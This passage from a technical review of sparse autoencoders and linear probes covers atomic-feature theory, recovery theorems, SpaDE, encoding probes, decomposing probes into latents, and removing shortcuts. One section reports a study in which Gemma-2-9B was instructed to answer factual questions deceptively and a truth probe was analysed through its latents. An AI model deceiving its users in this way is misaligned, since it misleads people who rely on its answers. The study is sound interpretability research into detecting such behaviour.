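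In the study of 113 datasets, SAE probes improved with more active latents but hardly improved with larger dictionaries. If the atomic theory is right, this suggests that either most of the labelled concepts weren't atoms or the large autoencoders had too few active latents. The results are too rough to show which, partly because the probes combined many latents instead of using the best one.

### How strong is the case for atoms?

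The three predictions follow from the postulate, but confirming them doesn't prove it. Autoencoders can agree because they share a bias, or because they pick up the same patterns in the texts. For example, if a collection contains many questions about calories, any method that detects frequent patterns might find them, whether or not the network builds its activations from atoms.

The comparison between the two embedding models raises the same problem. Of the 131,072 latents in each of the largest autoencoders, about 11,000 had a counterpart in the other whose activity correlated with theirs at 0.7 or higher. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest that different models may share the same atoms, but only 8% of the latents matched, and those could reflect the texts more than the models. Repeating the tests on an untrained network would help separate these explanations. If as many latents persisted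 there, persistence would reveal little about what the trained network had learned.

The predictions are also easy to satisfy. The theory requires only that "many" latents persist, and the formula with α = 2 guarantees about 1.6% at a size of 4,096, so a result of 5% would have fit the theorem as well as the actual 70%. The tests are stronger evidence against the view that autoencoders only split features as they grow, because that view predicts that general latents disappear.

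Embedding models may also be a favourable case. Their developers train them to summarise a whole text for search, so broad topics probably account for much of the variation. A language model's activation at a single token must also help predict the next word and may contain features that are harder to separate. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg describe testing such activations as a natural next step.

Another doubt is whether an autoencoder comes close to the lowest possible loss. Researchers can't check this directly because nobody knows the lowest loss for a real network. In the artificial tests by Barin Pacela and colleagues, most autoencoders learned wrong dictionaries even when a better one was available. The postulate also requires exact equality, but Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls towards a constant above zero as autoencoders grow. This remaining error could arise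 because the autoencoders had too few active latents, which would be consistent with the theory, or because part of the activation isn't a sparse sum of atoms.

### Other theorems about recovery

The recovery principle applies to any method of computing the latent values. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about an autoencoder with tied weights, no offsets and no sparsity penalty. For features arranged as opposite pairs or regular polygons, they report that the best encoder reads each feature with that feature's own representation vector. It generally fails to recover the features unless they are so sparse that almost every input contains at most one.

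The earlier colour encoder has this form. An example from Cui and colleagues also has three vectors 120 degrees apart. The true values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No method could recover the true values, because 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. The encoder fails because three features are active in two dimensions, a case that the atomic theory excludes from the start.

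The claim about the best encoder also seems too broad, because it covers autoencoders with more latents than there are features. Four latents pointing along u, −u, v and −v reconstruct every two-dimensional activation perfectly, with at most two active at once. The colour encoder has a positive error on mixtures, so it can't be the best when four latents are available.

The positive result for extremely sparse features requires that no two representation vectors have a positive dot product. At most 2d vectors in d dimensions can meet this requirement. An activation with 3,500 dimensions could therefore store no more than 7,000 features, far fewer than the millions of latents in the largest dictionaries.

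As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues give more weight in the reconstruction loss to dimensions that seem to mix fewer features. On Pythia-160M, this raised the average interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points. The gain is only weak evidence of better feature recovery, because dictionaries with nearly random vectors can also score well on interpretability.

Neither of these theories explains how training would find the right dictionary. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a particular training algorithm recovers all the features under certain statistical conditions. They assume, much as the atomic theory does, that each activation is a sparse sum of features with non-negative values. They believe their proof is the first such guarantee for training a sparse autoencoder.

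Chen and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent activates rarely without going permanently inactive. This replaces both the sparsity penalty and the TopK rule. The proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm. The version they recommend in practice, Group Bias Adaptation, has only experimental support. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and learned more consistent features across runs than TopK did. If the result holds for larger models, some of the differences between the features autoencoders learn come from the training method rather than the network.

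### Does the design decide what an autoencoder finds?

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, offer a different way to describe both methods. They argue that each autoencoder design assumes a certain geometry and misses concepts that don't fit it. An encoder first computes a list of scores v, then replaces it with the closest list in an allowed set S:

h = the member of S that minimises ‖h − v‖².

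For ReLU, S contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, the lists may also have at most k nonzero entries.

The set S determines the region of activation space in which each latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a plane. A linear probe with a threshold has the same kind of region, but its plane is fitted using labels. A TopK latent is active where its score is among the k highest, so its region is shaped like a group of pyramids with their tips at the origin. This shape suits concepts that point in different directions. But TopK gives every input the same number of active latents, even though some concepts need more dimensions than others.

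Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected a cluster far from the origin with an F1 of 1. For a cluster closer to the origin, which no straight line could separate from the others, their F1 never exceeded 0.5. A linear probe would have the same difficulty, because training on labels can't help when no line separates the cluster from the others.

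In another test, five clusters each occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

To avoid both problems, the researchers designed SpaDE, which compares each activation with learned points, called prototypes. Its latent values are the non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that lie closest to the scores

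vᵢ = −λ‖x − wᵢ‖²,

where wᵢ is a prototype and λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, and λ = 1, the latent values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. SpaDE had an F1 of 1 on both of the two-dimensional clusters. Its best latents also had the highest F1 scores on activations from a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech, and from an image model, where they were ten classes of object.

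These results favour SpaDE partly because each input belonged to just one concept. But a text can be about both tennis and Paris. With 100 sports and 100 cities, a dictionary of directions needs 200 vectors, whereas a dictionary of prototypes might need 10,000, one for each combination. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts, and they don't claim that SpaDE is the best design for every purpose.

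Bhalla and colleagues describe the same choice in terms of directions and points. If concepts are directions, the reconstructions form a cone, because each latent can grow without limit, whereas if concepts are points, the reconstructions stay within the shape that has those points as its corners. For the circle of weekdays, the features can be the axes if concepts are directions, or the individual days if concepts are points. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they would lead a researcher to list different features.

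This is hard to reconcile with a single set of atoms. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest that curved arrangements can arise from atoms that tend to be active together, and they found small groups of latents that reproduced such arrangements for dates and colours. But all their autoencoders used TopK, so their tests can't show whether the persistent latents depend on that design. To test the two views against each other, one could train ReLU, TopK and SpaDE autoencoders on the same activations and check whether the same common features appear in all of them. Because SpaDE uses points instead of directions, the comparison would have to match latents by their activity, not their decoder vectors.

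## How can labels and reconstruction be combined?

A linear probe uses labels to predict a concept, while a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations without labels. Whether to use labels and what to predict are separate choices, so researchers can also use labels when reconstructing activations. They can use an autoencoder's latents to decompose a trained probe, or find a candidate concept with an autoencoder and then train a probe for it.

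### Supervised feature dictionaries

The simplest way to rebuild an activation from labels is to use averages. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for a task in which GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary". They labelled each sentence with three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. The vector for one value of an attribute is

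u(next name = Mary) = E[x | next name = Mary] − E[x],

the average activation over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. The reconstruction is the overall average plus one vector for each attribute. It resembles the output of an autoencoder with three active latents, except that the labels determine which features are active, and an active feature always has the value 1.

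If a yes-or-no attribute is present in a share p of the texts, its "yes" vector is 1 − p times the difference of class means, so correlated attributes distort both in the same way. Researchers can reduce this problem by building sentences from templates, which lets them vary the attributes separately.

Makelov and colleagues used the dictionary as a benchmark for autoencoders. They replaced activations with reconstructions and checked whether GPT-2 still gave the right name the higher probability. They also tested edits, such as subtracting the "John" vector and adding the "Mary" vector. An edit succeeded if GPT-2 predicted the same next word as it did with an activation from a real sentence containing the new name. In the main comparison, autoencoder edits could change only two latents.

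A dictionary could pass the editing test without separating the attributes. If it had one latent for every combination of names and order, swapping a single latent would replace the whole activation. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

Autoencoders trained with the standard sparsity penalty on the task's sentences preserved GPT-2's answers well but were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. TopK autoencoders and another recent design were competitive with the supervised dictionary, especially when the researchers could choose the best latents for each edit. Standard autoencoders trained on general web text did worse on both tests.

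The benchmark works only if researchers know the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues found this choice crucial. They took their attributes from an earlier study that had traced how GPT-2 solves the task, but few tasks are understood that well.

### Encoding probes

Regression can separate correlated features that a difference of means mixes together. In the correlated tennis data, the difference of means was a₁ + 0.6a₂. A regression that predicts the activation from both the tennis and cheerfulness labels gives a₁ and a₂ separately, because x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ holds for every text. A regression on the tennis label alone gives a₁ + 0.6a₂ again, so the researcher still has to think of labeling cheerfulness.

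Gaofei Shen and colleagues call such a regression an encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability*, a different paper from the image-model study mentioned earlier with the same main title. They predict activations from several groups of labelled features at once. To measure one group's contribution, they remove it, refit the regression, and record how much the share of unexplained variance rises.

In the tennis data, removing either label leaves 23.5% of the variance unexplained, while removing both leaves 100%. Either label can explain the remaining 53%, because the two features usually occur together. Each feature's contribution is therefore only the variance that the others can't explain. Unlike probe accuracies, these contributions are on a common scale.

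The researchers applied this method to wav2vec2, a speech model, using about 230,000 short stretches of audio. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and averaged over classes. Yet removing the speaker labels from the encoding probe worsened its reconstruction less than removing the phonetic features did, so the speaker explained less of the activation despite being easier to read.

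The contrast was sharper in a version of the model trained to identify speakers. In its last layers, the speaker labels explained nearly all the variance that the features could explain, and removing the phonetic features barely changed the total explained. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from those layers with accuracy well above the baseline. An autoencoder trained on those layers would probably have few latents for speech sounds, since leaving such latents out would barely increase its reconstruction error.

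Probes for grammar in the text model BERT might merely detect which word is present. However, removing grammatical features from the regression increased the unexplained variance even when word embeddings remained, so the grammar labels explained some variance that the embeddings did not. But the embeddings don't fully capture word identity, and the grammar labels could partly make up for what they omit.

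Comparisons between feature groups also depend on how many numbers describe each group. When the researchers compressed the word embeddings from 100 numbers to 25, the embeddings kept only about 57% of their contribution in a speech model. An encoding probe also doesn't test whether a feature affects the model's output, so a feature that explains little variance may still matter to that output.

### Autoencoders with labelled latents

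Labels can also help train the autoencoder itself. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first train an autoencoder without labels, then continue training with additional losses that assign each labelled concept to its own latent. Thousands of other latents reconstruct the rest of the activation. The researchers tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that answers questions about invented people, using six concepts such as birth date and university. Swapping one concept for another through the concept latents succeeded 94.8% of the time.

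This makes a concept easy to find and change, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 stores the concept as a single feature because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the training objective imposes the one-to-one assignment. Related designs include *Concept-SAE* (2025), which rebuilds an image model's activations from predicted concepts, and *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026), which trains only a decoder on a predefined list of concepts.

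### Taking a probe apart

An autoencoder can help to explain a probe that already exists. If dⱼ is the decoder vector of latent j, hⱼ its value and e the reconstruction error, the probe's reading is

b · x = b · s + Σⱼ hⱼ(b · dⱼ) + b · e.

A latent's contribution to the probe's score is its value times the dot product of the probe vector and the latent's decoder vector. Only active latents contribute, so the sum for one text has few terms.

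Suppose a researcher trains a probe for harmful requests, but most harmful requests in her training set contain numbered lists and most harmless ones don't. The probe flags any text that scores above 2. For simplicity, the constant and the error are zero.

| Latent (invented) | b · d | Dangerous request with a list | Recipe with a list | Dangerous request in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of explosives | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
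| Numbered lists | 0.6 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 0 |
| Requests for dangerous help | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Total score | | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The probe flags the recipe and misses the one-sentence dangerous request. The contributions show why, since the list latent accounts for most of the first score and all of the second. From the dot products alone, the researcher would have suspected the explosives latent, which is inactive on all three texts. To check this diagnosis, she can remove the numbering from her texts and see whether the scores fall. She can then balance the formatting across the two classes and retrain the probe.

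Feeding the probe vector into the autoencoder's encoder as if it were an activation doesn't work. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show why for steering vectors in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, and the same reasons apply to probe vectors. A steering vector is much shorter than a typical activation, so the encoder's offsets dominate the result. In one test, the most active latent had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for a vector of zeros. Lengthening the vector didn't help, because activations also contain a constant component that the vector lacks.

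The encoder also can't return negative values. Of the latents active on the prompts used to build the vector, 51% were more active on the negative prompts, so their true coefficients should be negative. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the latent values. This works for a difference of means because the decoder is linear, so the vector equals the sum of each latent's decoder vector times the difference in its average value, plus the difference in average error.

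### Does the model use the same latents as the probe?

A latent can drive a probe's score without affecting the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B, instructing it to answer factual questions deceptively. They obtained their truth vector by regressing activations on labels for whether a statement is true and whether it is negated. An encoding probe returns this kind of vector, but they used it as an ordinary probe, with an AUROC of 0.98.

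The researchers ranked the latents by the size of b · d, and separately by how strongly a small change in each latent would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 in each ranking shared only 12 latents. They then removed 16 latents at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 latents chosen by b · d and activity together | 17.6% |
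| 16 latents ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 latents with the largest b · d | 6.1% |
| 16 latents with the largest effect on the preference | 5.4% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |
| The whole truth vector | 18.1% |

The first group changed almost as many answers as removing the whole vector did, and it changed the probe's reading the most. So the probe and the model used overlapping information here, and dot products alone would not have been enough to find it. The changes did not make the model honest. In one run with the latents ranked high on both lists, 86 of 90 changes were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

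Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of the main analysis because its most heavily weighted latents depended on the penalty. They compared the top 30 latents under a strong penalty with the top 30 under no penalty, and only 7% of the latents on either list were on both, though accuracy stayed at 98% or higher. A list of latents can therefore explain one probe without explaining the concept. The study covers one layer of one model, and its autoencoder reconstructed the activations only moderately well.

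### Finding and removing shortcuts

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger check by changing the inputs themselves. They trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from the activations of a medical image model. Using an autoencoder, they found that latents for a red or pink background influenced the classifier. When they made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Redness made the classifier less likely to label a lesion as melanoma.

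They then trained a new classifier after adding random amounts of the red direction to the activations, which made redness useless as a clue. Redder images now lowered its accuracy on melanomas by about 5 percentage points instead of 21.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reduced a classifier's reliance on gender without training on balanced data. The classifier had learned to predict profession from biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A person inspected the latents behind its decisions and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some for language associated with women. Removing them almost eliminated the dependence on gender in a test set where profession and gender were independent. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with other autoencoders and chose the latents automatically, and removing latents again gave most of the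 improvement.

Automatic versions of the original experiment are also used to benchmark autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses a probe trained on the unwanted label, such as gender, to help choose latents. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that at standard settings the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, and advises against using the score to compare autoencoders. This finding doesn't undermine the original experiment, which measured the classifier's behaviour directly.

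### From a candidate to a tested probe

The two methods can also be used in sequence. A researcher uses an autoencoder to find a candidate concept, labels examples of it, trains a probe on them, and tests the probe on data from a different distribution. Most of the evidence for these steps comes from separate studies.

| Step | Labels needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate | An outcome for each text, if she ranks latents by it | Little with a public autoencoder; otherwise training on hundreds of millions of tokens or more |
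| Label examples | A few positives to several hundred examples | Little, unless a language model does the labelling |
| Train a probe | No more | One run of the model per text and a quick fit |
| Test on shifted data | New ones, unless the old ones remain valid | One more run per text |

For the first step, the headline and speech experiments show that latents can suggest concepts worth testing. The main danger is chance matches, which Korznikov and colleagues point out will occur among the tens of thousands of latents in a dictionary. If 65,536 latents were each active on a random half of texts, about 64 of them would match the labels of ten texts perfectly. Testing on new texts would quickly expose such matches. Training a new autoencoder takes the most compute, and Chanin used between 300 million and 1.5 billion tokens for each one on Gemma-2-2B.

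When a concept is rare, a latent can greatly reduce the number of texts a researcher has to label. If one text in 1,000 contains the concept, finding 100 positives at random means labelling about 100,000 texts. If half of the texts that activate the latent contain the concept, about 200 are enough. But these positives include only cases the latent detects, so a probe trained on them could miss the same cases the latent misses, such as the word "short" in the first-letter example. The researcher should therefore also look for positives among texts where the latent is inactive, for example with a keyword search.

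The earlier comparisons are good evidence for training a probe instead of using the latent as the detector, since probes usually did better. How much this helps depends on the labels. The probes that beat every autoencoder on SynthSAEBench were trained on 2 million activations with known features, so a person who labels 200 texts shouldn't expect the same result. Adding a question to the prompt can reduce the number of labels needed, but it requires extra computation for every text.

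Shifted tests are easiest to make when a researcher can alter the inputs without changing the right answers. For example, recolouring a photograph doesn't change the diagnosis, and removing the numbering from a request doesn't make it harmless. The melanoma study came closest to the full sequence, although it started with a trained classifier instead of a new concept. Its final test covered only the shortcut found with the autoencoder, so the new classifier could still depend on other shortcuts.
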